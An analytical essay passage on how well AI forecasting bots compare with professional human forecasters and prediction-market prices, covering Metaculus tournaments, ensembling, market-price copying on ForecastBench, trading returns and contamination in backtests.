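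A season's results show that the bots are ahead only if their measured lead is larger than half the width of the interval. If their true lead were exactly that large, the measured lead would fall short by chance about half the time. To have an 80% chance of being detected, the true lead must be about 1.4 times as large, which is the figure in the table's last column. In spring it was about 5 points, roughly the lead the bots would have if they forecast 63% whenever the Pros forecast 60% and the event happened. In the first four seasons it was between 12 and 15 points, so only a very large lead was likely to be detected.

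If scores vary between questions as much as they did in spring, detecting a true lead of one point would take about 2,600 questions, or 26 seasons of the same size. Growth in a lead is harder to detect than the lead itself, because the scores from both seasons are uncertain. Comparing two seasons as precise as spring would have a good chance of detecting growth of about 7 points, but would usually not detect growth in the bots' lead from 2 points to 6.

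The average score across spring and summer, with more weight on spring because it was more precise, is −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. This is the series' best estimate for 2026. Either side could have a small lead, but a bot lead of more than about two points is unlikely. A near tie is consistent with the likely parity on ForecastBench, but the bots do not yet have a measured lead in these tournaments.

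### Individual Pros against individual bots

The comparison looks worse for the bots when forecasters are scored individually instead of as teams. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot. The top Pro averaged 25.3 peer-score points per question, and the top bot averaged 20.5. Wilson reported that by summer only four Pros outscored every bot, and Pros held six of the top ten places, down from nine. Such rankings depend heavily on luck, so the drop from nine to four is only a rough measure of the change, although the team scores moved in the same direction.

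Part of the individual Pros' advantage probably comes from working together. Each can read the other nine forecasts before settling on one, so an individual Pro's forecast already draws on the group's judgment. The bots forecast without seeing the Pros' work, and Metaculus combines their answers only afterwards. This would explain why combining forecasts seems to help the bots more than the Pros. It also means that the individual ranking doesn't compare a bot with a Pro working alone.

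Adding bots to the team helps only if they are good. In summer, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In spring, performance also declined once the team grew beyond about ten bots.

### Why a bot could win the Cup

On 5 September 2026 a bot won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Bots also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hindustan Times reported that the Cup had hundreds of entrants, and that its questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who hadn't been passengers on a particular ship. In the spring Cup, people had taken the first two places and a bot from Preseen had come third. While the summer Cup was under way, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning it, according to Astral Codex Ten.

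This does not contradict the FutureEval result, because the winner faced different opponents. The Pro team's forecast is the median of forecasts from ten carefully selected people. The Cup has no such team, and the people who choose to enter it are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. But the difference between teams and individuals can't fully explain the results, since four Pros individually also beat every bot in the summer FutureEval season.

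Luck also has a large effect on the rankings in a Cup, which has only about fifty questions. In the spring bot tournament, which had nearly 300, the 95% intervals for the ten best bots' average scores were about 8.5 points wide. With the same variation and only fifty questions, they would be about 21 points wide, while those ten averages differed by less than 6 points. Chance therefore partly determines the order of the good forecasters at the top of a Cup, and the more strong bots enter, the more likely one of them is to win. Rankings also change a lot between Cups. In July, partway through the summer Cup, only two of the people from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots, Preseen-Chestnut, had dropped from the spring top ten to 40th.

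The Cup also gives the most points to forecasters who are close to the right answer for the longest time, while FutureEval scores only the forecasts in place when a question closes. A bot can easily repeat its research whenever there is news, but few people will do that for fifty questions over four months. This probably helps the bots in the Cup, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

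But the winner probably wasn't just lucky. Jeffrey Liang, who built the bot alone, was also leading a separate competition for AI systems at the time. Liang estimated that the bot took less than 150 hours to build and cost a couple of thousand dollars in computing and data. It beat entries from four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

In early 2025, a simple bot that Metaculus had built on OpenAI's o1 model came 25th out of 617 people in the same competition, then called the Quarterly Cup. Metaculus warned that this didn't necessarily make it better than 95% of them. Points accumulate over the season, so people who answer only a few questions finish low even if their forecasts are good. *Telling the Future*, despite its author's work with Preseen, described the tournament successes of 2026 as closer to exhibition results than to stringent head-to-head contests. That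 seems right, since the Cup is good evidence that bots can compete with keen, experienced human forecasters but much weaker evidence about which side is better.

### Better models or better scaffolds

Metaculus also runs plain bots, which do one round of news search, use a standard prompt and combine five forecasts. The prompt has changed little since 2024, so most of the improvement in these bots comes from the models. The best score among them is rising by about 0.9 points per question each month. When it launched FutureEval under its new name in February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected from such trends that AI could pass its community's combined forecast by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. The first date was slightly too early, since the best plain bot was still approaching the community's score in May.

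Single seasons show the trend less clearly. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots with different models. GPT-5.1 came first with 11.3 points, while the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6. OpenAI's o3, which had clearly won a year earlier, was still fourth with 8.5. The intervals for all three overlap, so their order is uncertain. The effect of longer reasoning is clearer. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. If the setting made no difference and the pairs were independent, this would happen about once in 256 tries, but the pairs weren't fully independent because they all answered the same questions.

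Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that adding a good scaffold to a strong model improves accuracy as much as about nine months of progress in plain models, or about 8 points at 0.9 points a month. The estimate rests on the autumn 2025 tournament, where the five best scaffolded bots beat the plain version by 5 to 11 points per question. That range is equivalent to about six to twelve months of progress, so "nine months" is a rough midpoint. It may also be too high for a typical good scaffold, because luck will have helped the five best of many bots.

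Several people in the field told Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 that nine months was too low, because scaffolds had improved since the estimate. By November, the blog put the gap at about six months. These views are partly compatible, because a gap measured in months depends on how fast plain models are improving. The same 8-point gap would shrink from nine months to about six if the models started gaining 1.3 points a month.

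The best plain bot came first in the first quarter of 2025 and second out of 96 in the next, then fell to 14th out of 134 in autumn and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus takes this as a sign that scaffolding keeps improving. The best plain bot's rank clearly fell between the middle and the end of 2025, but the last two ranks are both just outside the top tenth of the field, so they don't show any further change.

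The spring ranking also mixes the effects of scaffolds and newer models. Bot makers could switch to a new model during the season, while Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged. Nine of the ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered its survey used GPT-5.4, while the best plain bot used GPT-5.1. Some of that bot's distance from the top therefore comes from its older model, but the ranking doesn't show how much. Using GPT-5.4 correlated more strongly with performance (0.42) than anything else in the survey, though with 33 features tested, this could still be chance.

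Building a good scaffold doesn't seem to require a large company, since seven of the ten best bot makers in spring were hobbyists. The winning bot, GreeneiBot2, runs several kinds of research at once, including news searches and screenshots of the web pages that will be used to settle the question, and then combines several forecasts. Metaculus describes this design but doesn't attribute the bot's success to any part of it. The choice among the better search services appears to matter little. Eleven bots that ran the same model with different research set-ups had mostly similar scores, and the top two scored 3.47 and 3.23.

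### Combining models that make different mistakes

Nearly all the best systems combine several forecasts, and the benefit depends on how much the forecasts differ. With squared errors, the relationship is exact:

error of the average forecast = average error of the forecasts − variance of the forecasts.

Suppose one model forecasts a 90% chance of an event, another forecasts 50%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The average forecast, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts, so averaging identical forecasts would not reduce the error.

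In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, tested which models are worth combining. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from the second-quarter 2025 tournament, whose outcomes were already known, and five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open model they had trained further on forecasting questions. They scored every way of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

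Grok was only the third most accurate model by itself, but removing it lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where answering 50% to everything scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing the specially trained model lowered the score by 0.6 points, and removing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. GPT-5 and Gemini tend to make similar forecasts, so removing one has little effect if the other remains, while Grok's forecasts differ more from theirs.

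The formula predicts the direction of this result, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best of 101 combinations and measured its score on the same 113 questions, which makes it look better than it would on new questions. They consider the order of the models' contributions reliable and the exact sizes approximate. Since they report no confidence intervals, even the order could differ on another set of questions.

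The same principle may explain why bot teams of two and teams of ten did about equally well in spring. If most of the top bots relied on GPT-5.4, they probably shared many of its mistakes. Combining models will also help less in future if frontier models become more alike as they improve, and any further lead will then have to come from better individual forecasts.

### Human forecasters use AI too

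The standard set by the Pros can also change, because top forecasters use AI in their own work. Hindustan Times quotes Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, who treats the company's AI like another professional on the team.

Experimental evidence suggests that help from an AI assistant improves accuracy, at least for ordinary forecasters. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with access to an AI assistant. One group's assistant gave advice in the style of a superforecaster. Another group's was designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older model that gave no numerical predictions. People with either of the newer assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. Excluding one question with extreme results, the improvement was 41% with the superforecaster-style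 assistant and 29% with the overconfident one.

Deliberately bad advice helped a surprising amount. Perhaps people used the assistant for information and ignored its numbers, or even a poor forecast from a newer model was better than their own. There were also only six questions, and a single one had a large effect on the result. The study didn't find consistent evidence that weaker forecasters benefit more than stronger ones, but a Pro might still gain much less than 24%, since a Pro has much less room to improve than a typical participant and may already do most of what the assistant suggests.

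The head-to-head scores are now so close to zero that even a modest gain for the Pros from AI help would matter. If that help raised the probability the Pros gave to actual outcomes by 5%, the bot team's score would fall by about 5 points even if the bots forecast just as well as before. That is about the smallest lead that the spring season was likely to detect. The scores could therefore stay near zero for years while both sides improve. A second team of Pros who agreed to work without AI would show how much of the Pros' accuracy comes from the tools, and whether bots already forecast better than unaided humans.

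## Comparison with market prices

Anyone can read a market price for free, whereas consulting superforecasters or Pros costs money. A model is useful to someone who already has the price only if it adds information, and a good Brier score doesn't show that it does. Suppose a market gives event A a 60% chance and event B a 20% chance, and only A happens. The price scores 0.10. A program that repeats the price gets the same score, and averaging its forecasts with the price changes nothing. Another program gives the events 90% and 50% and scores 0.13, which is worse, but averaging its forecasts with the price gives 75% and 35%, which improves the score to 0.0925.

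A forecaster can therefore add information to the market price without being more accurate than the price. Researchers have tested AI for both, mostly with ForecastBench's public data, and it does worse in these tests than in comparisons with people.

### What copying the price earns

ForecastBench's entrants can repeat the market price they are shown, as GPT-4.5 mostly did. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment complained in July 2026 that nobody had checked whether the newer systems did the same. Dominus checked in August and found correlations above 0.95 in 77 of 531 sets of forecasts. A high correlation alone doesn't prove copying, because a good forecaster should often agree with an accurate price.

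Dominus also calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price shown with each question. In August 2026, market prices on the day forecasts were due had an average squared error of 0.0769. The price shown is ten days older, which adds about 0.0076 to the error. The total of 0.0845 corresponds to 70.93 on the Brier Index. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher than that and Cassi's system 5.67 points higher. But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries, about three quarters, scored 70.93 or less and would have done at least as well by copying the price shown.

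The benchmark's organisers also run their own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. Dominus compared 30 of these pairs. Scores were higher with the price in 29 of them, and the median gain was 15.66 index points.

| Forecast | Brier Index (higher is better) | Equivalent Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.25 |
| Median run without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
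| Median run with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copy of the shown price | 70.93 | 0.085 |

The median forecasting run with access to the market price was still less accurate than the price itself, so models made their forecasts worse on average when they departed from it. However, these medians combine models from a two-year period, so they don't show that the best models improved at forecasting without the price.

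Dominus then tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, against the market price. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, two entries looked significantly better, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017). Luck alone should have produced about two such results, because about 90 entries were close enough to the price to look significantly better by chance, and an entry exactly as good as the price will do so about 2.5% of the time.

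Dominus argues that these two p-values need no correction because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This argument is good for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's reference since 2024, but weak for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system for its rank on market questions, and most of those questions were presumably also in Dominus's test.

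Dominus describes 442 of the 527 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the test uses adjusted scores, which compare entries with the newer price from the day forecasts were due. An entry that copied the shown price on thousands of questions could easily count as significantly worse. The newer price is a fair standard for systems that can look it up, but not for a plain model without web access. The 527 entries also include many old models, so the proportion that did worse is weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

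*TimeSeek* (2026), a test of AI agents on prediction markets, also found that models do best against the market when its price is near 50%. This is partly because prices near 50% leave more room for improvement. If prices are well calibrated, perfect foresight would improve the expected Brier score by 0.25 at a price of 50%, but by only 0.029 at 97%.

Markets forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions very well. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast them about as well as the market did. According to the system's explanation of one forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Superforecasters reportedly did better, and gave a cut in September 2025 a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s. That difference improves the Brier score on one question by less than 0.01, and the Fed makes only eight scheduled decisions a year,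 so the test provides little evidence about who is better.

### Information beyond the price

Subtracting the market price's Brier score from each forecaster's score doesn't show which ones add information beyond the price, because every score changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) illustrates this with ForecastBench's first round, in which the price beat all 130 model set-ups. The closest set-up was GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, and 14 of the top 15 had been given the price.

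A better test is whether the forecast helps to predict the outcome once the price is known. The researcher fits one formula that predicts outcomes from the price alone, and another that uses both the price and the forecast. The gain is called the incremental log-likelihood:

average of ln(probability of the actual outcome from price and forecast ÷ its probability from price alone).

The gain is measured in nats. If the price alone typically assigns the actual outcome a probability of 70%, a gain of 0.001 nats raises this to 70.07%, and a gain of 0.09 nats raises it to 76.6%. Copying the price produces no gain. Forecasts that are too extreme can still produce a large gain, because the second formula is fitted to moderate them. The measure therefore detects useful information even in forecasts that should not be used without correction.

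The June 2026 preprint names no individual authors. Vaticinus Research develops forecasting systems, so it has some interest in showing that ordinary models are not enough. It analysed 370,972 forecasts from 25 rounds, made by models ranging from GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 families. On average, a model's forecasts added about 0.001 nats of information beyond the market price.

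This figure includes a correction for chance. Including an extra number in a formula slightly improves its fit to past data, even if the number is random. With N questions, the expected improvement is 1/(2N), or 0.002 nats for 250 questions. The correction reduced the models' average from 0.0046 to 0.0012 nats, so most of the apparent information was due to chance.

The information that models' forecasts add to the market price did not rise over the two years. The fitted trend is −0.004 nats a year, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to −0.002. The evidence for a fall is weaker than the evidence against a rise, because rounds had about 250 resolved questions in 2024 and 2025 but only 40 to 100 in 2026. With so few questions, the correction for the newest models is between 0.005 and 0.0125 nats, several times the size of the quantity being estimated. Models released in 2026 average −0.0024 nats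 after correction. Forecasts can't remove information from the price, so the negative average means that these models' forecasts improved the fit by less than random numbers would be expected to.

The models became better at forecasting without a market price, but the amount they added to the price's accuracy did not increase. They may have been learning what traders already knew. Alternatively, prices may have improved too, in which case the models could have improved a lot without adding more.

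Most of these forecasts also came from plain models that could do little research, though some were given a few news articles. A model without information about the past month has little chance of correcting a price that reflects it. But missing news doesn't seem to be the whole problem. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared models with prices on Manifold, a play-money market, at each model's training cutoff, when traders had no newer information than the model. The models' Brier scores were still 1.61 to 2.64 times as high as the market's.

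In the Vaticinus analysis, systems from outside teams, which do research, added 0.0040 nats of information beyond the market price. The difference from plain models is barely significant (p = 0.04), and the signal nearly disappears when the best round is left out. The preprint also predates Cassi's system passing the superforecasters on market questions. Its result is good evidence that scaling up plain models had not produced information beyond the price by early 2026, but much weaker evidence about the best research systems.

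### The superforecasters in the two analyses

Vaticinus Research reports about 0.09 nats for the superforecasters, some 75 times the figure for the models. The comparison was needed to show that the measure can rise well above zero on such questions. One round is enough to show that, but not to establish how much superforecasters usually add. The estimate comes from 23 people and 56 questions, all from July 2024. On those 56 questions, the preprint found a gap of 0.087 nats between models and superforecasters, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177, so the true gap could be close to zero or twice as large as the estimate. The ratio of 75 is even less reliable, because the models' figure is so close to zero that a tiny change in it would double or halve the ratio.

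Dominus used the same superforecaster round but got a much smaller lead over the price.

| | Dominus | Vaticinus Research |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median, Brier score | 0.083 | 0.087 |
| Market price, Brier score | 0.100 | 0.131 |
| Superforecasters' lead | 0.017 | 0.044 |
| Resolved questions | 57 | 56 |

The two analyses must have used different prices. Dominus included an extra question, which could only increase the market price's total squared error, yet that total is lower in Dominus's data (about 5.7, against 7.3). Dominus used the price from the day forecasts were due, while Vaticinus Research apparently used the shown price, from ten days earlier.

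The superforecasters had nine days to work on their forecasts and could follow the news during that time, so some of what they added to the older price may have been news that traders had also taken into account by the deadline. Using the newer price instead removes about three fifths of their lead in Brier score, but nobody seems to have recalculated the 0.09 nats with it. Scoring the plain models on the same questions doesn't solve this, because most of them had no news from those days either.

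Some of the remaining lead could come from correcting known biases in market prices, such as the overpricing of long shots, which requires no special knowledge of the events. Vaticinus Research tried to separate the effect of these corrections from that of real information about the events, but had too few questions to do so.

The superforecasters probably had information that market prices in July 2024 did not reflect, but less than the preprint suggests. In Dominus's data, Cassi's lead over the market was slightly larger than the superforecasters' lead. If Cassi's lead is real, at least one AI system adds information to the market price, and the preprint's contrast between people and models doesn't extend to the best systems.

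### Improving a price with a weaker forecast

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, worked out when a less accurate forecast is worth using. Let g be the existing forecast, f the model's forecast and y the outcome. The combined forecast is g + λ(f − g), where λ is the weight on the model, and the best weight is

λ = −mean[(f − g)(g − y)] ÷ mean[(f − g)²].

The weight is positive if the model's forecast tends to be above the price when the price is too low and below it when the price is too high. For events A and B, the best weight is one third, which gives combined forecasts of 70% and 30% and a score of 0.09.

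The test covered 4,974 questions and used four freely available models from OpenAI and Meta, which could neither search nor see the existing forecast for each question. The existing forecasts came from markets, crowds of forecasters or, for about a tenth of the questions, statistical methods. The best model scored 0.0946 (lower is better), and the existing forecasts scored 0.0757 after recalibration. Combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones, using weights based only on earlier questions, gave a score of 0.0732. This was an improvement of 3.35% over the recalibrated forecasts (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%), although the models alone were much less accurate.

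The gain was about 0.0037 on Manifold but only 0.0004 on Polymarket, where the interval included zero. Across markets and crowds, the models' average weight fell from 20% in the quarter of questions with the fewest participants to 3% in the quarter with the most. Participation isn't the same as accuracy, but models probably have less to correct in busy markets.

Showing the models the existing forecast made them more accurate but less useful for improving that forecast. Their Brier score improved from 0.1017 to 0.0979, but the possible gain from combining their forecasts with the existing one fell by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. If this holds for stronger models, ForecastBench reduces what its entrants could add to the market price by showing it to them. Vaticinus Research saw no such loss in its own comparison, but its models could add almost nothing even without seeing the price.

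The gain also looks larger than the preprint's 0.001 nats. For a small correction, an improvement of x in the Brier score equals roughly x ÷ 2p(1 − p) nats, where p is the price. If we use the existing forecasts' score of about 0.075 for p(1 − p), the gain of 0.0025 is about 0.017 nats. That is more than ten times the preprint's figure for plain models and about a fifth of its figure for superforecasters. Thin markets can't fully explain the difference, because the preprint's "liquid" prices also included Manifold and two forecasting crowds. Combining four models and hiding the existing forecast from them probably both helped.

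Contamination could also explain the gain. Tiwari and colleagues collected the models' forecasts after the outcomes were known. They used only questions dated at least 31 days after each model's training cutoff, but some outcomes may still have reached the training data. On 1,173 later questions set aside as a check, the gain was almost as large, at 0.0023, but the interval included zero, running from −0.0004 to 0.0049. The models were also much less capable than the best models of 2026, so the study can't show whether more capable models add more.

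Other results on combining model forecasts with market prices are mixed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system that was less accurate than the price on heavily traded markets, but a blend that gave the system about a third of the weight was more accurate than the price alone. *ForecastGym* (2026) found no such benefit. At its last test point for each question, the market's squared error was 0.176. The error was 0.179 when four models were given 20% of the weight, 0.189 when they were given half, and 0.219 for the models alone. A blend's squared error is a quadratic function of the models' weight, and the quadratic through these figures increases from zero weight onward, so no positive weight would have helped.

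### What trading profits show

A forecaster who is more accurate than the market price should be able to profit by trading, and some people with AI systems have. Theo Summer, who went on to co-found Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Hindustan Times called this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. The newspaper also reported in September 2026 that FutureSearch's AI had gained 6% since June on a portfolio that started at $100,000.

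Summer's result is extraordinary, which is why people heard about it. Going from $35 to $1.94 million takes just under 16 doublings. If a million people repeatedly bet everything they had on fair coin flips, about 15 would win 16 times in a row. Real traders don't bet like that, but the best returns on a large market will still involve a lot of luck. Kiplinger's *Stop Betting on Prediction Markets*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that fewer than 2,000 of Polymarket's 1.6 million accounts had made 67% of the profits.

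People can also make this much money without any known use of AI. Hindustan Times' *Kalshi trader ‘Kenobi’ makes nearly $2 million, scores $928K from Nvidia bet* (2026) describes Edwin Dorsey, a former hedge fund worker who made almost half of the year's profit on a single bet.

Luck is still unlikely to fully explain Summer's results. Agarwal (2026) reports in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* that Preseen's bot came first out of 164 in Metaculus' autumn 2025 tournament. Agarwal led the investment in Preseen and so is not neutral, but Metaculus keeps the tournament scores. The tournament win is better evidence of forecasting skill than the trading profit, because every entrant had the same questions and scoring rule.

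A bot can trade skilfully without having better judgment than the market. Suppose a contract trades at 40 cents when a court publishes a ruling that makes the event almost certain. A bot that reads the ruling within a minute can buy at 40 cents. The other traders make the same forecast once they have read the ruling, and an hour later they agree that the contract is worth 95 cents. Astral Codex Ten suggested that speed and diligence explain much of the AI traders' success, since a bot can look for mistakes in hundreds of markets a week. Summer told the blog that the feat could not be repeated, because the AI had already taken the easy profits and competitors with similar systems had arrived.

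Many of the easiest mistakes to find are in thin markets, where few people trade and nobody can bet much. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* simulated a $100,000 portfolio in February 2026, using the real offers on Kalshi. The company's AI found 24 worthwhile bets among 153 markets, but the simulation could place only about half the money. The AI and the market disagreed most about whether SpaceX would make more than 12 launches that month, with the AI at 45% and the market at 6%, but only $60 worth of that contract was available at an acceptable price. A trader with $35 doesn't have this problem at first, which is one reason percentage returns on tiny stakes can be so high.

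*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found a similar limit for statistical models that use opinion polls. None would have made money against Kalshi on the presidential contests, which drew more than $200 million, but one clearly beat Kalshi on individual House districts, which accounted for less than 0.1% of the money in Kalshi's election contracts.

The 6% gain is hard to interpret without knowing how many independent bets produced it. If a portfolio puts half its money into 24 equal and unrelated bets at 50 cents, luck alone gives its return a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The standard deviation would be smaller with more bets and larger if the bets were related. In the February simulation, four positions holding about 31% of the money placed depended on whether Jasmine Crockett or James Talarico would win the Democratic nomination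 for the Senate in Texas. The real portfolio that started in June may have been more diversified.

*Prediction Arena* (2026) offers a fairer sample because it gave a group of AI models real money and reported the average return for all of them, including the losers. Between 9 February and 9 March 2026, they lost 22.6% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on Polymarket, where they could choose from all the available markets. Since the same models had very different returns over the same period, much of the result must have come from something other than their forecasting ability. Models can also lose money through mistakes that have little to do with forecasting. Free Systems' *Can AI Reason About Politics?* mentions a bot that reportedly lost $100,000 because it bought a contract for the wrong week.

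A public record of every forecast, with the market price at that minute, would be more informative than the profits. It would include the thin markets where nobody could bet much, and would show whether the forecasts still beat the price an hour later, once slower traders had read the news. Profits will probably become an even poorer measure of accuracy as more traders use AI. Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other founder, told Hürriyet Daily News that AI systems will soon dominate these markets. Prices would then reflect much of the information these systems use, and the typical system could stop making money even while its forecasts kept improving.

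## Tests on past questions and the problem of contamination

Live tests can't be scored until the events they cover are resolved. To get results faster, developers use backtests, which test models on events whose outcomes the tester already knows. The tester picks a past date, tries to hide everything published after it, and asks the model for a forecast as of that date. One run can cover thousands of questions and produce a score within hours, so a developer can try dozens of prompts and search methods before live questions resolve. Backtests also let developers compare a new model's forecasts with those people made years ago.

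A test can provide less evidence than its number of questions implies. *AIA Forecaster*, a report by a team at the hedge fund Bridgewater, uses 1,610 questions, but these come from only 322 prediction markets, with five forecast dates for each. Different questions can also depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues describe a system that forecasts American politics in 2025 as of September 2024. If it treats one candidate's victory in the presidential election as certain, it has roughly an even chance of doing very well on a large share of the questions. When developers test many systems on the same period, the system with the best score may simply have guessed the election correctly.

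Contamination is a more serious problem, because it can make a model look like a good forecaster when it has seen the answers.

### How the future leaks in

The most direct source of contamination is the training data. Text from 2025 includes the result of the 2024 election, so questions about that election test the memory of a model trained on that text. Related facts can also reveal an answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of training a model on who won an election and then testing it on who would win the primaries.

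Testers try to avoid contamination by using only events after the training cutoff, but stated cutoffs are unreliable. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the model normally answered as if it had no later information. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. They couldn't rule out a lucky guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. Still, developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. Some cutoffs cover only the main training run, not the later training on people's ratings of the model's answers.

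Search engines can also leak answers to past questions. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize. Even pages that really are old can leak information, because today's search engine selects which ones appear. A search for "jan 6" restricted to the years before 2020 returned an article on the Electoral College, which became relevant to that date only when rioters stormed the Capitol in 2021.

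El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common this is by collecting about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, using Google's date filter to exclude anything published after the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. One page was a missile database from 2017 that had been updated through 2023. Another was a 2016 article with a link in its margin to news of a 2023 missile launch. Missing information can also be a clue. For example, a timeline of US-Iran conflict that runs to 2025 without mentioning a war reveals that there was no war by 2024.

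El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer. With only clean pages, it scored 0.242 (lower is better), about the same as with no pages. With only the pages that contained major clues or the answer, it scored 0.108. Leaks would improve scores less in most backtests, because these questions all had a known leak and the model saw only the leaking pages.

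Finally, the choice of questions can reveal the answers. For example, if a 2025 backtest includes a resolved question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used dataset, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in this way. If a model that would normally score 0.20 got 3.8% of its questions exactly right as a result, its average would improve by 0.0076, which is about half a year of progress as measured by ForecastBench.

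Questions written from news reports after the event have a similar problem. One was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anybody would think of asking that unless it had happened. The dataset also included questions whose answer was no, in an attempt to balance such questions, but Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in them.

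### How leaks can create a scaling trend

If every model benefited equally from leaks, a backtest would flatter all of them but still rank them correctly. But newer models usually have later cutoffs, so a fixed set of questions leaks more answers to them. If a model has seen a share s of the answers, its measured score is

(1 − s) × true score + s × score on the leaked questions.

Suppose two models both have a true Brier score of 0.20. The older one has seen none of the answers and scores 0.20. The newer one has seen 20% of them and scores 0.02 on those, so its average is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.164. The newer model appears better by 0.036 although it is no better at forecasting. ForecastBench's best overall scores improved by about 0.016 a year, so this false gain equals more than two years of progress at that rate.

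Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, found an even larger effect in a real comparison. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 0.21. Contamination therefore made the slightly weaker forecaster look better by 0.068, equal to more than four years of progress at ForecastBench's rate.

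They also tested whether instructions could solve the problem. They gave nine models Metaculus questions from before and after their cutoffs and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. If the models could ignore what they had learned later, they should have done about equally well on both sets, as human forecasters did, with scores of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. The instruction closed only 48% of the models' gap between the two sets. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on geopolitical ones, perhaps because the training data contain much more about wars and elections.

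Reading the models' reasoning doesn't reliably reveal contamination either. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, more than 98% of the answers contained no reference to later events, yet much of the gap remained. In one example, a Gemini model forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It gave a base rate of 10–20% and then answered 4%. There was no ceasefire, but readers can't tell from the written reasoning whether the low forecast came from good judgment or memory.

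Models trained for long reasoning had a larger gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067). If this holds generally, contamination could create a scaling trend even among models with the same cutoff, because the more capable ones would benefit more from the same leaks. Leaks through search can have a similar effect. When Bridgewater tried different models in its system, gpt-oss-120b got the best score on the market questions, at 0.1076, against 0.1195 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.1242 for o3. The team called this result "a mirage" after finding that 17% of the model's news searches had leaked information and that these searches affected 57% of the questions.

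*Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, a July 2026 study, shows how contamination can change a whole ranking of models. It tested 15 models on Manifold questions without search and compared their results on an initial set of 208 questions with their results on 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff.

| Average forecast of | Initial set | Clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten commercial models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
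| Five small open models | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| Gap | 0.091 | 0.028 |

In percentage terms, the gap fell from 35.8% to 8.9%. The small models scored about the same on both sets, so the clean questions were probably not much harder. The rankings of individual models on the two sets had a correlation of only 0.53. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to ninth, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from fourteenth to sixth.

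However, the test conditions were poor for measuring skill. The best single model scored 0.273 on the initial set, which is worse than answering 50% to everything, so the ranking may depend more on which models were least overconfident than on which knew most. Some of the commercial models' advantage on the initial set could also come from more recent background knowledge rather than leaked outcomes. The study is good evidence that contaminated rankings are unreliable, but 94 questions answered without search can't show that the real difference between large and small models is only 9%.

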